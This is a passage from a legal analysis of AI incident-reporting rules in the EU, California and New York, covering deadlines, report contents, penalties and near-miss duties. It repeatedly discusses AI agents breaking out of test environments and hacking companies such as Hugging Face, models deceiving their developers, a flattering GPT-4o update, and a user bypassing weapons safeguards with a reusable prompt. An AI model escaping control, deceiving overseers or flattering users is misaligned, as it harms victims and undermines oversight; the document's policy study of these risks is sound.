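| Did one of the Act's four harms follow? | Depends on the damage | Depends on the damage |
| State laws: did the model act without meaningful supervision? | Usually not | Yes |
| State laws: did the developer lose control? | Probably not | Arguably, but someone must also be killed or injured |
| State laws: did the model deceive its developer? | Rarely | Possibly, in OpenAI's case |

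With the criminal involved, the research exemption would no longer apply in the EU, but OpenAI could then argue that a competent hacker could have done the same without its model. Under the broad reading of the Code, OpenAI would have to report the case either way. In California and New York, a report would be even less likely, because the criminal's supervision would mean the attack was not the relevant kind of conduct, and no model would have escaped anyone's control.

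Data protection would also work differently, because a model has no legal obligations to breach. When a criminal copies personal data, his own breach of the GDPR can make the incident reportable. If an agent copies the data during a test, the breach has to be the developer's or the victim's, so a developer that reports on this ground may be disclosing its own breach.

The largest difference is in the legal consequences outside the reporting laws. Hamza Chaudhry of the Future of Life Institute told KQED that if a foreign state had carried out the Hugging Face intrusion, people would call it cyber-espionage, and it could lead to indictments or sanctions. Nobody can indict an agent, and OpenAI did not intend the attack. A legal nonprofit has nevertheless sued OpenAI under California's computer crime law, and OpenAI calls the case completely without merit.

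## How the reporting deadlines differ

Once an event qualifies, the developer has between 24 hours and 15 days to tell the authorities, depending on the law and the harm. New York's ordinary limit of 72 hours is usually the shortest, but a company that has signed the EU Code of Practice has two days to report a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure. The limits also start at different moments, which can affect the due date more than their length does.

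### The limits and what starts them

| Rule | Time limit | Counted from |
|---|---|---|
| EU Code: serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days | Awareness of the model's involvement in the incident |
| EU Code: serious cybersecurity breach | 5 days | Same |
| EU Code: death | 10 days | Same |
| EU Code: serious harm to health, property or the environment, or infringement of fundamental-rights obligations | 15 days | Same |
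| EU Code: updates on an unresolved incident | At least every four weeks | The initial report |
| EU Code: final report | 60 days | Resolution of the incident |
| AI Act itself | "Without undue delay" | Not specified |
| California | 15 days | "Discovering" the critical safety incident |
| New York | 72 hours | A determination that a critical safety incident has occurred, or learning facts sufficient for a reasonable belief that it has |
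| Both states: imminent risk of death or serious physical injury | 24 hours | Discovering that a critical safety incident poses that risk |

The Code's deadlines are in Measure 9.3, which Zacherl reproduces. California's are in section 22757.13 of its Business and Professions Code, available from the legal publisher Counsel Stack. New York's are in section 1422 of its General Business Law, available from the New York State Senate as *Reporting* (2026).

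A company that has not signed the Code, such as Meta, has no fixed number of days to report an incident in the EU. It must report "without undue delay", which might give it more time than a signatory in a complicated case and less in a simple one. The AI Office will probably still use the Code's limits as a benchmark. Signatories have some flexibility too, because the limits apply "save in exceptional circumstances", which the Code does not define.

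One event can fall under several of the Code's deadlines. If a cyberattack steals data and also leads to a death, the signatory must report within the five days allowed for the breach, even though a death alone would allow ten.

### Why the starting point can matter more than the number of days

All these deadlines depend on what the developer knows, so slow detection delays the report under every law. The earliest of the three intrusions in Anthropic's own tests happened in April 2026, but the company had identified all three only by 24 July. If the AI Act covers those tests and a serious breach is enough, the five-day limit started in July, three months after the first intrusion. OpenAI connected the Hugging Face attack to its own test on 20 July. If the event had qualified, a report counted from that day would have been due on 23 July under New York's limit, 25 July under the Code's and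 4 August under California's.

The Code's reporting period can start before the developer understands what happened. Anthropic took ten days to map the 2025 espionage campaign. If it learned of a successful intrusion on the first day, a five-day limit would have expired halfway through the investigation.

Measure 9.3 also has a flaw, because its deadline can pass before an incident becomes reportable. An incident is reportable once the signatory establishes or reasonably suspects that its model led to the harm, but the deadline runs from when the signatory learns that the model was *involved*. Suppose a developer learns on 1 May that a poisoner who killed someone had used its model, and on 20 May finds the first sign that the model's answers contributed to the death. Under a literal reading, the ten-day deadline was 11 May. The sensible reading is that the clock starts only when the signatory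 has reason to suspect the causal link. A company that relies on this reading should record when its suspicion arose.

New York has two triggers joined by "or", and the deadline probably runs from the earlier one. If a developer could choose the later one, it could always wait for its own determination, which would make the reasonable-belief trigger pointless. The sponsor's statement in the New York State Senate's *Landmark AI Safety Bill Signed Into Law* also supports the earlier date, because it describes a duty to report "any time they reasonably believe" an incident has occurred. The reasonable-belief test is partly objective, since it depends on whether the facts the developer has learned are *sufficient* for a reasonable belief. Employees who have those facts can't delay the deadline by declining to draw the obvious conclusion.

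In California, the deadline depends on the meaning of "discovering", which the reporting section does not define. It could mean learning facts that point to an incident, or confirming that those facts meet the legal definition. The wording gives some support to the second reading, since the developer must discover "the critical safety incident" and not merely signs of one. But the law lets a developer amend its report when it discovers more, so the legislature evidently expected some first reports to be incomplete.

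New York's act also supports the early reading, because its 24-hour duty uses the word "discovers" too. If "discovers" meant "confirms", a New York developer with a reasonable belief would have to file its ordinary report within 72 hours, but might not have to give an urgent warning until its investigation ended a week later. The legislature is very unlikely to have wanted the urgent warning to come after the ordinary report. New York's text doesn't bind a California court, but a developer in California would be unwise to rely on the later date.

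Evidence from outsiders can also trigger a reporting deadline. In September, independent researchers published evidence that OpenAI's agents had targeted the RubyGems registry in May and had tried, among other things, to exploit a recently discovered vulnerability. According to Euractiv, OpenAI answered that the agents had used the registry for harmless tasks and that it could not confirm the allegation about vulnerabilities. If a similar case involved enough harm to qualify, good evidence from outsiders could give the developer a reasonable belief under the RAISE Act, or a reasonable suspicion under the Code, before it had confirmed the incident itself.

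### Why a plot does not start the 24-hour clock

The 24-hour duty in the state laws does not cover a planned attack, even an imminent one, because the risk must come from a *critical safety incident*, which nearly always requires harm that has already occurred. The duty is therefore useful mainly for events that are still unfolding, such as when a model has escaped its developer's control, injured one person and may be about to injure others. Deception by a model is the one case in which the duty could apply before anyone is hurt. If an agent deceives its developer in a way that shows materially increased catastrophic risk, and is about to cut the power to an intensive-care ward, the developer has to warn someone within 24 hours, but it would not have to if a human user had the same plan.

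The developer must choose an authority that suits the incident, such as the police or a public safety agency. It must also file the ordinary report. In New York, that report is still due to the DFS office within 72 hours, as *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* points out, and California's provision has the same structure. The EU Code has no equivalent requirement to notify an emergency authority. Its shortest deadline is two days, and the report goes to a regulator that cannot send emergency help.

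### A cyberattack that all three laws cover

Suppose a customer gives an AI agent stolen passwords and a general instruction to cause disruption, then stops watching. The agent attacks a company that runs hospitals in France and New York. It disables the hospitals, wipes their patient records and the backups, and causes $1.4 billion in property damage. The attack is a critical safety incident in both California and New York, even on the stricter reading, because the agent acted without human supervision and the losses exceed $1 billion. The attack is also a serious incident in the EU, because the permanent loss of the records makes the disruption irreversible. The developer has signed the Code, and its model is above both computing thresholds.

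At 09:00 on Monday 1 March 2027, the developer traces the attack to the customer's account. It already has the hospitals' loss estimates, so it now has a reasonable belief that all of this is true. It confirms the facts on 8 March.

| Due date | What is due | Recipient |
|---|---|---|
| 2 March, 09:00 | Urgent warning, if patients' lives are still at risk | A suitable authority |
| 3 March | Initial EU report | AI Office, and national authorities where applicable |
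| 4 March, 09:00 | New York report | DFS office |
| 16 March | California report, if "discovering" means having a reasonable belief | Cal OES |
| 23 March | California report, if "discovering" means confirming | Cal OES |
| 31 March | First EU update, if the incident is unresolved | Same as the initial EU report |
| 60 days after resolution | Final EU report | Same |

The date of the update is based on the developer filing its first EU report on the last permitted day. The urgent warning is due on 2 March under the early reading of "discovers" and on 9 March under the late reading, by which time the danger to patients might well have passed.

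If the hospitals could restore everything from backups, the five-day limit for a serious breach would apply instead of the two-day limit, and the report would be due on Saturday 6 March. The Code does not distinguish between working days and weekends.

In a real case, the developer would probably not have a good estimate of the losses so early. Suppose the estimate is $600 million on 1 March and passes $1 billion only on 20 April, with too few deaths and injuries to meet the other threshold. The EU report would still be due on 3 March. On the stricter reading of the state laws, the reports would be due on 23 April in New York and by 5 May in California, assuming the early reading of "discovering". New York's report would be due seven weeks after the EU's, despite the state's 72-hour limit. The urgent warning could help patients most in March, but it would not be due then because there would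 not yet be a critical safety incident. If any harm from a catastrophic risk is enough, all the state deadlines would run from 1 March.

The deadline for the final EU report depends partly on when the developer acts. Under the Code, an incident is *resolved* when the signatory has adopted corrective measures to rectify the harm, "if possible", and to assess and mitigate the related systemic risks. The incident can therefore be resolved even if the hospitals can't recover their records. If the developer completed its measures on 30 April, it would owe updates on 31 March and 28 April and a final report by 29 June.

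### What each report must contain

The EU requires much more information than either state. An initial report under the Code must give the start and end dates, the harm and the victims, the chain of events, the model involved, and a description of the material that shows what the model did. It must also give the signatory's response and any action the signatory recommends to the authorities. The signatory can leave its root cause analysis, including any safeguards that failed, for a later report.

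Each state requires the report to give only the date, why the incident qualifies, a short plain statement of what happened, and whether it was associated with internal use of a model. Neither state expressly requires the developer to name the model, identify the victims or explain how it will prevent a repeat. In the hospital example, a one-paragraph report might satisfy California, while the AI Office would eventually receive a full investigation report.

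The state reports are short, but the requirement to give reasons makes them legally awkward. A developer that reports a doubtful case out of caution has to explain why it qualifies, which means arguing against the position it might want to take later. Signatories to the Code are assured that a report is not an admission of wrongdoing. New York's reporting section contains no such assurance, although under the New York State Senate's *Violations* (2026) a large developer may still argue that someone else was responsible for the harm.

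The rules on missing information differ too. A signatory to the Code must fill gaps in its first report with later updates. In both states, a developer that learns more may amend its report but doesn't have to. The DFS office might change this in New York, because the New York State Senate's *Rulemaking authority* (2026) allows it to consider requiring information after a critical safety incident.

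Signatories also have to keep the relevant documentation for at least five years from the date of the document or the incident, whichever is later. If several similar incidents occur within the reporting period, signatories may include them all in the report on the first incident, as long as they meet the deadline for that incident. This would help a developer if a criminal had used its model against 17 organisations in a month.

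As act legal points out, the Commission's template for these reports lacks a field for whether a report is initial, intermediate or final. Cal OES also uses its incident portal to collect large developers' periodic summaries of the risks from internal use.

### Who can see the reports

The public cannot get incident reports through either state's public-records law, but other officials may see them. In California, the Attorney General or Cal OES may send a report to the legislature, the governor, the federal government or appropriate state agencies, and when doing so must "strongly consider" any risks to trade secrets, public safety, the developer's cybersecurity and national security. In New York, the DFS office may send reports to other government bodies and *may* consider the same risks. It must also consider sending each report to the state's Attorney General, who can sue the developer.

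Article 55 of the EU AI Act refers to the Act's general confidentiality rules, which protect trade secrets and other sensitive information. The Commission has still discussed whether a company has filed a report, as it did over RubyGems. Californian officials have said less about any filing on the Hugging Face breach.

Press accounts conflict on what OpenAI has filed in Brussels. Euractiv wrote on 18 September that OpenAI had reported the Hugging Face hack but not the German wiki, which contradicts The Next Web's account of the wiki. Herbosch also writes that OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face incident to the AI Office. If Euractiv is right, OpenAI reported the more serious event and left out the doubtful one, which suggests that it takes a fairly narrow view of its duty to report.

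California will be the first to publish systematic information. Cal OES's first annual summary is due on 1 January 2027, according to the State of California's *Report Section 22757.13 of the Business and Professions Code*. New York's annual reports start a year later and must also include any changes to the law that the DFS office recommends. Neither office appears to have published a count of filings yet.

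These summaries may reveal very little. Few events meet the definition, and if Cal OES received only one report in a year, almost any detail could identify the developer. Both states must also omit information that would compromise trade secrets, a developer's cybersecurity, public safety or national security. Neither Article 55 nor the Code requires the AI Office to publish a summary.

### Penalties for late or missing reports

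The EU can impose by far the largest fines. Hennis (2026), in *OpenAI Filed A Serious Incident Report It May Not Have Owed*, notes that Article 101 of the AI Act allows fines of up to 3% of a provider's annual worldwide turnover. For a company with €20 billion in turnover, that is €600 million. The states' maximum penalties are between $1 million and $3 million per violation.

Missing one of the Code's deadlines doesn't automatically violate the Act, because the Code is voluntary and the Act forbids only "undue" delay. A signatory that reported a breach on the seventh day, two days late, would still have to justify the delay. The AI Office can now ask for such explanations. It sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026, three weeks after it gained its enforcement powers, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*.

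New York's penalty applies when a large developer "fails to report an incident as required", which arguably includes reporting late. The Attorney General could therefore seek a penalty for lateness alone, though victims cannot sue under the act. The amount of the penalty depends on the severity of the violation.

Only large developers face these penalties, so a smaller frontier developer has the same 72 hours to report under New York's law but faces no stated penalty if it misses the deadline.

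### When a federal rule can replace the state report

Both states let a developer follow a federal standard instead, if the state office has designated it. The standard must be intended to assess, detect or mitigate catastrophic risk, and its reporting requirements must be "substantially equivalent to, or stricter than" the state's. It can be a guidance document rather than a law, so a developer could in principle choose to follow guidance that is voluntary at the federal level. Once it did, failing to meet that guidance would violate state law.

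One state might accept a federal standard that the other does not. If a federal agency adopted a ten-day limit, Cal OES could reasonably treat it as stricter than its own 15-day limit, but the DFS office could hardly call it equivalent to its 72-hour limit. A developer would then follow the federal rule for California and still file separately in New York.

New York also requires a developer that uses a federal substitute to send the DFS office a copy of each report at the same time as it files with the federal authorities. California has no such requirement, so Cal OES could designate a standard and then stop receiving reports from the developers that chose it. Only federal standards can be designated, so a report to the AI Office can't replace a state report, even though it contains far more information.

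### What companies say about identifying incidents

A developer can meet a limit of two or three days only if the employees who spot a problem know whom to tell. California's law already requires large frontier developers to describe in their safety frameworks how they identify and respond to critical safety incidents. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* will require them to do so "in detail" from January. A company that promises in its framework to review every suspected incident within six hours could face a penalty in New York for breaking that promise, even if it files its report on time. That risk gives its lawyers a reason to keep the framework vague.

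Before these laws took effect, companies had published very little about their procedures for reporting incidents. In a November 2025 survey, the Future of Life Institute found no public framework for reporting serious incidents at Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta or xAI. OpenAI told the institute that it did have internal procedures, including formal response plans, escalation thresholds and staff on call, and that it had withdrawn an update that made GPT-4o too flattering.

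The Chinese developer Z.ai gave the most specific answer about speed, describing a named incident commander, a round-the-clock duty roster and a 24-hour protocol for contacting government agencies about particular risks. Z.ai is also under a different kind of rule, because its duty to report can begin with the misuse itself. According to the institute, China's 2023 measures on generative AI require providers to report users' misuse to the authorities.

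Euractiv reports that in September 2026 OpenAI announced an internal framework for reporting incidents faster. The framework covers models that take unexpected actions, so it would help with another incident like the one involving Hugging Face, but not necessarily with a case where reviewers had banned a user's account for violence.

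## Misuse that need not be reported: reassessment duties and proposals to cover near misses

Misuse that harms nobody can still oblige a developer to reassess its model. In the EU, a company that has signed the Code of Practice must repeat its full risk assessment if the misuse seriously weakens its case for selling the model, and must send the result to the AI Office. In California and New York, a developer must reassess a model after misuse only if it has promised to do so in its own safety framework.

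### From detected misuse to a new assessment

The process under the Code starts with monitoring. Measure 3.5, in Zacherl's copy, requires signatories to gather information about a model for as long as it is on the market, to tell whether its risks are still acceptable. One method it lists is collecting information about "breaches of the model's use restrictions" and any incidents that follow. A company that bans people for asking about weapons already has this kind of information. Signatories must take the listed methods into account but don't have to use all of them. A company with its own chatbot must monitor the model as part of that product, so OpenAI must look at what people do in ChatGPT and can't rely on laboratory tests alone.

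The AI Office has encouraged this. At a meeting with signatories on 17 July 2026, it explained how analysing real use can complement the tests a company runs before release, according to CADE's *Fourth GPAI Signatory Taskforce meeting discusses AI safety and copyright obligations*.

The signatory's findings can affect its safety framework, which covers all its models, and its Model Report. Measure 1.3 requires a review of the framework every 12 months, or sooner if the signatory has reasonable grounds to believe that events have "materially undermined" the framework's adequacy or the company's adherence to it. Measure 7.6 requires an update to the Model Report when the signatory has reasonable grounds to believe that something has materially undermined its justification for accepting the model's risks. Both measures give near misses as an example of such grounds.

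To update a Model Report under Measure 1.2, the signatory must repeat the full assessment, although it can reuse any parts that are still valid. It identifies the systemic risks, analyses each one, partly by testing the model, and decides whether they are acceptable. If they aren't, it adds safeguards and starts again. In the meantime it must restrict, withdraw or recall the model "as necessary". A reassessment can therefore burden a company far more than an incident report, which by itself only gives the AI Office information.

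Once the company has internally approved an updated Model Report or framework, it has five business days to give the AI Office access.

A company that has not signed the Code has no Model Report to update and no five-day limit to meet, but Article 55 still requires it to assess systemic risks. The AI Office may therefore have to ask the company what it has learned from misuse.

### How serious a near miss must be

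Most near misses will not require a new assessment, because of the word "materially". However, Measure 7.6 could be read more strictly. One of its examples is simply that serious incidents or near misses involving the model "have occurred", whereas Measure 1.3 refers to near misses that are likely to indicate unacceptable risks. Since the drafters included that limit in Measure 1.3, a regulator could argue that they deliberately left it out of Measure 7.6 and that any near miss is enough to require a new assessment.

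That reading would be unworkable. A near miss is any situation in which a serious incident could have happened, and a serious incident needs only one victim. If a chatbot helped ten people plan poisonings that they never carried out, its developer would have to do ten full assessments. It is better to read the example as illustrating the general test, not replacing it. The Code's recitals support this by calling for scrutiny in proportion to the risk. Even so, a signatory should be able to explain why it thought a near miss unimportant, because Measure 10.1 requires it to keep track of its key risk decisions and show them to the AI Office on request.

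Whether a near miss is material depends largely on what the company assumed when it released the model. The Code requires the company to include a safety margin that allows for people circumventing its safeguards. If the company expected a few skilled and persistent users to get through, one such user is not new information. Its justification fails, however, if it expected almost nobody to get through and a simple trick works most of the time. Each Model Report must also list the foreseeable conditions under which the justification would no longer hold, and if any of them occurs, that is itself a ground for an update. Stating these conditions precisely will leave the company with less to dispute later.

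The near miss must also concern a *systemic* risk. The Code names four that every signatory must assess:

- attacks or accidents with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear materials
- loss of control over a model
- large-scale, sophisticated cyberattacks
- manipulation of large populations or important decision-makers

Signatories must look for others too, but an ordinary romance scam is unlikely to reveal one.

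A near miss involving one company's model can have legal consequences for its competitors, because both measures also cover *similar models*. The Code defines these as models that a signatory assumes, based on the information it has, to have materially similar capabilities and tendencies. If Anthropic publishes a way in which users got weapons help from Claude, OpenAI may have to check whether the same method works on its own models and what that means for its Model Reports.

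Near misses with an older model can also affect newer ones. The Code lets a signatory skip some work for a model that is no riskier than a *safe reference model*, usually an older one that it has already assessed. The older model loses that status if there are reasonable grounds to believe its risks are unacceptable. The signatory then has six months to find another reference model or do the work it skipped.

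The AI Office would probably not accept a routine argument that a company's safeguards are no worse than its competitors' and that a failure therefore adds little to the danger people already face. Some safety frameworks contain "marginal-risk" clauses for when a competitor releases a potentially unsafe system. CADE reports that, at the July meeting, the AI Office said companies should use such clauses only in exceptional circumstances.

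Applied to the kinds of case discussed in earlier sections, the test gives these results:

| What happened | Does the Code require a new full assessment? |
|---|---|
| The model refuses a request for weapons help | No, unless the attempt reveals a weakness in the safeguards |
| A user gets expert-level weapons help but harms nobody | Probably, if the company relied on safeguards that turn out to be easy to bypass |
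| Hackers use a model to scout targets and go no further | Not for the scouting alone, but possibly if the model showed more skill or independence than the company had assumed |
| A scammer polishes phishing emails | No |
| A user writes about gun violence and loses the account | Probably not, because the conversations seldom reveal a new ability of the model |
| Agents break out of a test and hack a company | Probably, if the model is on the EU market |

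An unreleased prototype has no Model Report to update, but its escape could still give the company reason to review its framework, which covers models in development as well as those on sale. The dispute over whether the Act applies to testing would arise here too.

### An example: a failed safeguard and no victim

Suppose a signatory has justified releasing a model by arguing that its safeguards prevent almost everyone from getting expert-level help with chemical weapons. On Monday 1 March 2027, the signatory discovers that a user got past the safeguards with a short prompt that anyone could reuse, and that the model corrected the errors in his attempt to make a nerve agent. The police find that he never produced any. Nobody was hurt, so none of the three laws requires an incident report.

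The company blocks the prompt the same day, but its testers soon find several variations that still work. It now has good reason to believe that its justification no longer holds, so it must reassess the model. If the assessment takes six weeks and management approves the new Model Report on 12 April, the company must give the AI Office access to it by 19 April, seven weeks after the discovery. If the user had killed someone with the nerve agent and the company had suspected the link on 1 March, its incident report would have been due by 11 March.

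Under the Code, the company should complete an update "within a reasonable amount of time" after learning of the grounds for it, but the Code does not set the length of that six-week assessment. The five-day limit begins only once the update has the approvals that the company's own procedures require, so a slow approval process also delays the information. The AI Office could object that several months is unreasonable for a safeguard that anyone can bypass, but only if it already knew about the problem.

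The Code requires a signatory to send the AI Office an updated Model Report at least every six months for its most capable models, but two exceptions weaken this duty as a backstop for unreported misuse. The signatory can skip the update if the model's capabilities, tendencies and access to tools haven't changed. A newly discovered way around a safeguard may involve no such change, since the weakness was there from the start. The signatory can also skip the update if it will release a more capable model within a month, as companies that release models frequently often will.

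The updated report, if the company sends one, must describe the model's safeguards and their limitations, and include a changelog that explains why the company updated the report. The company can redact the report only where national security law requires it. But the Code doesn't require the report to identify the user, include the conversation or recommend what the authorities should do. The AI Office would learn that the model is less safe than it had thought, but might learn little about the man who tried to make a nerve agent.

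The case would be harder if the company had blocked every variation on 1 March, because it could then argue that its justification held again by that evening. That argument would be good if an engineer had accidentally switched off a filter, but much weaker if the company's tests had overlooked a whole type of bypass. Evidence that the original assessment was "materially inaccurate" is a separate ground for an update, and repairing the safeguard doesn't show that the tests would catch the next failure.

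If the company judges that the near miss was not material, the AI Office may hear nothing unless it asks or a related serious incident happens later. OpenAI, for example, lowered GPT-5's risk rating although its employees reportedly kept finding problematic answers. If its case for GPT-5 under the Code relied on safeguards that those answers showed to be weak, it should have reassessed the model. OpenAI may have done so, or may have had good evidence that the answers added little to what users could find elsewhere. Outsiders can't tell, because the Code requires companies to publish only summaries of their Model Reports, and only where necessary to assess or reduce systemic risk.

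### What California and New York require instead

Neither state law makes misuse alone a reason to reassess a model. Both require a large frontier developer to publish a safety framework, but they mostly let the developer decide what to commit to in it. Under the California Legislature's text, the framework must describe how the developer approaches ten subjects, one of which is revisiting and updating the framework, "including any criteria that trigger updates". The word "any" suggests that a developer could have no such criteria. Gluck points out that neither law explicitly requires particular tests.

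These criteria also concern changes to the framework, not the reassessment of a model. A company could learn that its safeguards against weapons requests are weak, decide that its general procedures are still sound, and leave the framework unchanged. The framework must also cover how the company reviews its risk assessments and safeguards, but only as part of a decision to release a model or use it extensively internally. Neither law expressly requires a similar review when evidence of misuse arrives later.

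A large developer must review its framework at least once a year and update it "as appropriate". If it makes a material change, it must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days of the change. The misuse that prompted the change does not start this deadline. The developer may redact the published version to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. It would have good reason to redact a description of a working bypass, so a reader might learn only that the developer had strengthened its controls.

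However, both states let the Attorney General enforce a large developer's own promises by seeking a civil penalty if it "fails to comply with its own frontier AI framework". Suppose a company has promised to reassess a model whenever it confirms that a safeguard against weapons help has failed. After such a near miss, it must reassess the model or risk a penalty. A company that promised only to review its safeguards "as appropriate" would have hardly any duty after the same near miss. New York requires a detailed framework, so that wording might be inadequate there, but California has no such requirement.

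Some companies may unintentionally make the Code's stricter test enforceable against them under state law. METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025), written for a hypothetical developer, covers both the EU Code and SB 53 and includes sections on monitoring and on updating Model Reports. If a real company published a document like this as its Californian framework, it would be committing in California to reassess a model when a near miss materially undermined its case for safety. California's Attorney General could seek a penalty if the company failed to do so. A company can avoid this by publishing separate frameworks or by stating that the European commitments apply only in the EU.

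Both states also prohibit frontier developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk from their models or about how they manage that risk. If a company tells the public that its safeguards reliably block help with nerve agents, discovers that they don't, and then repeats the claim, it may break the law, because the exception for statements made reasonably and in good faith would no longer protect it. It is less clear whether leaving the old claim on its website counts as "making" a statement. The ban may therefore lead the company to correct the claim, but it doesn't require a new assessment.

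Evidence of misuse is most likely to appear in a public document when the company releases its next model, because a large developer must then publish summaries of its catastrophic risk assessments and their results. The same applies to a "substantially modified" version of an existing model, but the company's framework sets out how it decides which changes are substantial. Stronger filters around an unchanged model might not count.

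Large developers also send the state regular summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from their *internal* use of models. These summaries do not cover a customer's attempt to make a weapon.

The table compares how quickly each route can inform a regulator:

| Route | What prompts it | Time limit |
|---|---|---|
| EU incident report, for signatories | The model's involvement in a serious incident | 2 to 15 days |
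| EU Model Report update | Something materially undermines the case that the risks are acceptable | A "reasonable" time for the assessment, then 5 business days after internal approval |
| EU regular update | The model is among the signatory's most capable | Every six months, with exceptions |
| State framework change | The developer materially changes its framework | Published within 30 days of the change |
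| State summary of internal-use risk | The developer has assessed risk from internal use | Every three months, or another reasonable schedule |
| State transparency report | Release of a new or substantially modified model | By the day of release |

Illinois has also enacted a frontier AI law covering transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting, according to AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026). A developer's duties after misuse may soon also depend on the wording of this third state's law.

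New York is the state most likely to close the gap without new legislation, because the DFS office can consider additional reporting requirements. A modest rule could require large developers to send the office any reassessment they make after a safeguard against a listed weapon fails. This would be easier to defend than a rule that restored the "safety incidents" of the June 2025 bill, because it would not change the definition of a critical safety incident and would cover only documents that companies already have. But it would not affect a company that never reassesses its model.

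### The case for reporting near misses

The main argument for reporting near misses is that catastrophes are rare and regulators need to learn before one happens. Whether a failed safeguard leads to a death may depend on the user's skill, how quickly the police act, or luck.

The EU's Medical Devices Regulation already works this way, as does the NIS2 Directive on cybersecurity. The regulation counts an incident as serious if it led to a death or "might have led or might lead to" one. An insulin pump's manufacturer may therefore have to report that the pump nearly gave a hospital patient a fatal dose, while a chatbot's developer doesn't have to report that the chatbot nearly helped someone poison that patient.

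Aviation is the usual model for reporting near misses. In the United States, NASA collects confidential reports of unsafe situations from pilots, air traffic controllers and others, removes the names and shares the lessons. The Federal Aviation Administration, which regulates airlines, generally does not penalise people for unintentional violations that they promptly report to NASA. People report because NASA cannot punish them and because reporting gives them some protection from penalties.

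Only part of this would work for AI. There are many thousands of pilots but only a few frontier developers, so removing a company's name from a report would rarely hide which company it was. People who misuse models also learn from whatever others publish and change their methods, a problem that aviation reporting does not usually face. Cybersecurity is a closer comparison because attackers there adapt too, and organisations often share details of an attack privately with one another before anyone publishes them. A near-miss system for AI would probably have to work similarly, giving full details to the regulator and other developers and much less to the public.

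Any such system also needs to define what it covers. The OECD's category of *serious AI hazards*, which "could plausibly lead to" a serious incident, is useful for research but too broad for a legal duty, since it could include the release of a very capable model. Policy work has since moved towards practical arrangements. The Future Society (2026) describes closed-door discussions at its Athens Roundtable on the institutions and infrastructure governments would need to prevent and prepare for serious AI incidents, building on the OECD's work on monitoring and reporting.

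### The objections

Companies ban millions of accounts, and a regulator would learn nothing from a report on each. This volume is the most obvious objection to a reporting duty, but it only rules out a duty to report all detected misuse. The law could cover only cases in which the company's own reviewers confirmed that a model gave substantial help with one of the Code's four systemic risks. Companies could also report similar cases together every month, and report immediately only when a bypass of the model's safeguards still works.

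Privacy is a weaker objection than it first appears, because a near-miss report would be about the model and wouldn't normally need the user's name, unlike a referral to the police, which is useless without one. The conversation can still reveal a person's identity, health or unpublished research, and a biologist may not want a government to read her work because a classifier misjudged it. But a company could usually describe the weakness without sending the whole conversation. The more serious danger is that a collection of working bypasses would be very attractive to hackers and foreign governments, so a regulator would have to store it much more securely than ordinary paperwork.

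Companies also worry about legal exposure. In the Tumbler Ridge lawsuits, the plaintiffs rely heavily on what OpenAI's reviewers knew eight months before the killings. A near-miss report would be a dated record of such knowledge, and a court might still order its release in a lawsuit even if it were exempt from public-records requests. However, the company's internal messages and logs already contain much of the same evidence, which limits the added risk. Legislators could reduce the risk further by making the report inadmissible as proof of fault, while leaving the underlying facts available to victims. The Code provides that a report is not an admission of wrongdoing, but it doesn't bar the report's use as proof of fault.

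The hardest objection to answer is that a near-miss duty could discourage companies from looking for misuse. A company that looks carefully will find more near misses than one that hardly looks, and would have to report more of them. It might then appear more dangerous, and its managers might decide to look less carefully. Neither state law expressly requires a developer to monitor its users, so a developer could avoid reporting near misses in California and New York by not looking for them. A near-miss duty in those states would need a monitoring duty alongside it, like the one in Measure 3.5 of the Code. Outside testers would also help, because they could find problems that a company chose not to look for. The Code requires signatories to give an adequate number of independent evaluators free access to their most capable models, and forbids retaliation against evaluators who follow its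 rules on testing and disclosure.

A narrow duty therefore seems workable. Developers would monitor for misuse and, within perhaps two weeks, report confirmed failures of the safeguards against the most dangerous uses. In the nerve-agent example, the AI Office would hear by 15 March instead of 19 April. The analysis would be less complete, but the Office could warn other developers while the bypass might still work on their models. Some reports would concern failures that turn out not to matter, but that seems acceptable because a company has to investigate a failure like this anyway.

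### The bills in Congress

Members of the US Congress have proposed three major bills on frontier AI, and their incident provisions could matter more than any change to state law. According to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026), all three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations of advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones. None of the bills would override stronger state laws, and none has passed.

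The bills differ in how a regulator might learn of a near miss:

- **FRONTIER Act.** The version introduced in July 2026 included incident reporting, independent audits and ongoing assessments, with duties that depended on the developer's size, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). Its sponsor spoke of "timely reporting of serious safety incidents", which sounds closer to reporting harm than to reporting near misses. Representative Lori Trahan has since revised the bill, and Hashim and colleagues call it the least prescriptive of the three.
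- **MONITOR Act.** Senator Adam Schiff's bill would require the government's approval before a company releases an advanced model. A regulator could then ask about near misses with the previous model before approving the next one, even without a separate duty to report them.
- **SAFE AI Act.** This discussion draft would put government evaluators inside AI companies. They might see a failed safeguard within days, without waiting for the company to decide whether it was material.

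An earlier House bill, introduced on 25 June 2026, would instead require developers to report their models' dangerous *capabilities*, according to PYMNTS's *House Bill Would Require Frontier AI Developers to Report Dangerous Activity* (2026). Under a rule like this, a company might have to tell the government that its model can give expert-level help with a nerve agent before anyone has asked it to. It would not necessarily have to report that a user had later got past the safeguards, because it would already have reported the capability.

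Companies may face external audits before any of these bills applies to them. Hashim and colleagues report that the White House's SI Force has given frontier developers until 31 December to hire external safety auditors. An auditor with access to a company's misuse records could check whether the company was right to treat a near miss as unimportant, which neither the AI Office nor the states can easily do now.

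The SAFE AI Act's sponsors can still decide what counts as an incident. The Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026) says the bill would require incident reporting but does not define an incident, and one sponsor says they are still seeking advice on the text. In the same announcement, Jacobs justifies the bill by pointing to models that "break out of test environments and hack other companies' systems". State officials say California's definition did not cover OpenAI's breach, so if the sponsors copied that definition, their law would probably not require reports of the events Jacobs cites.
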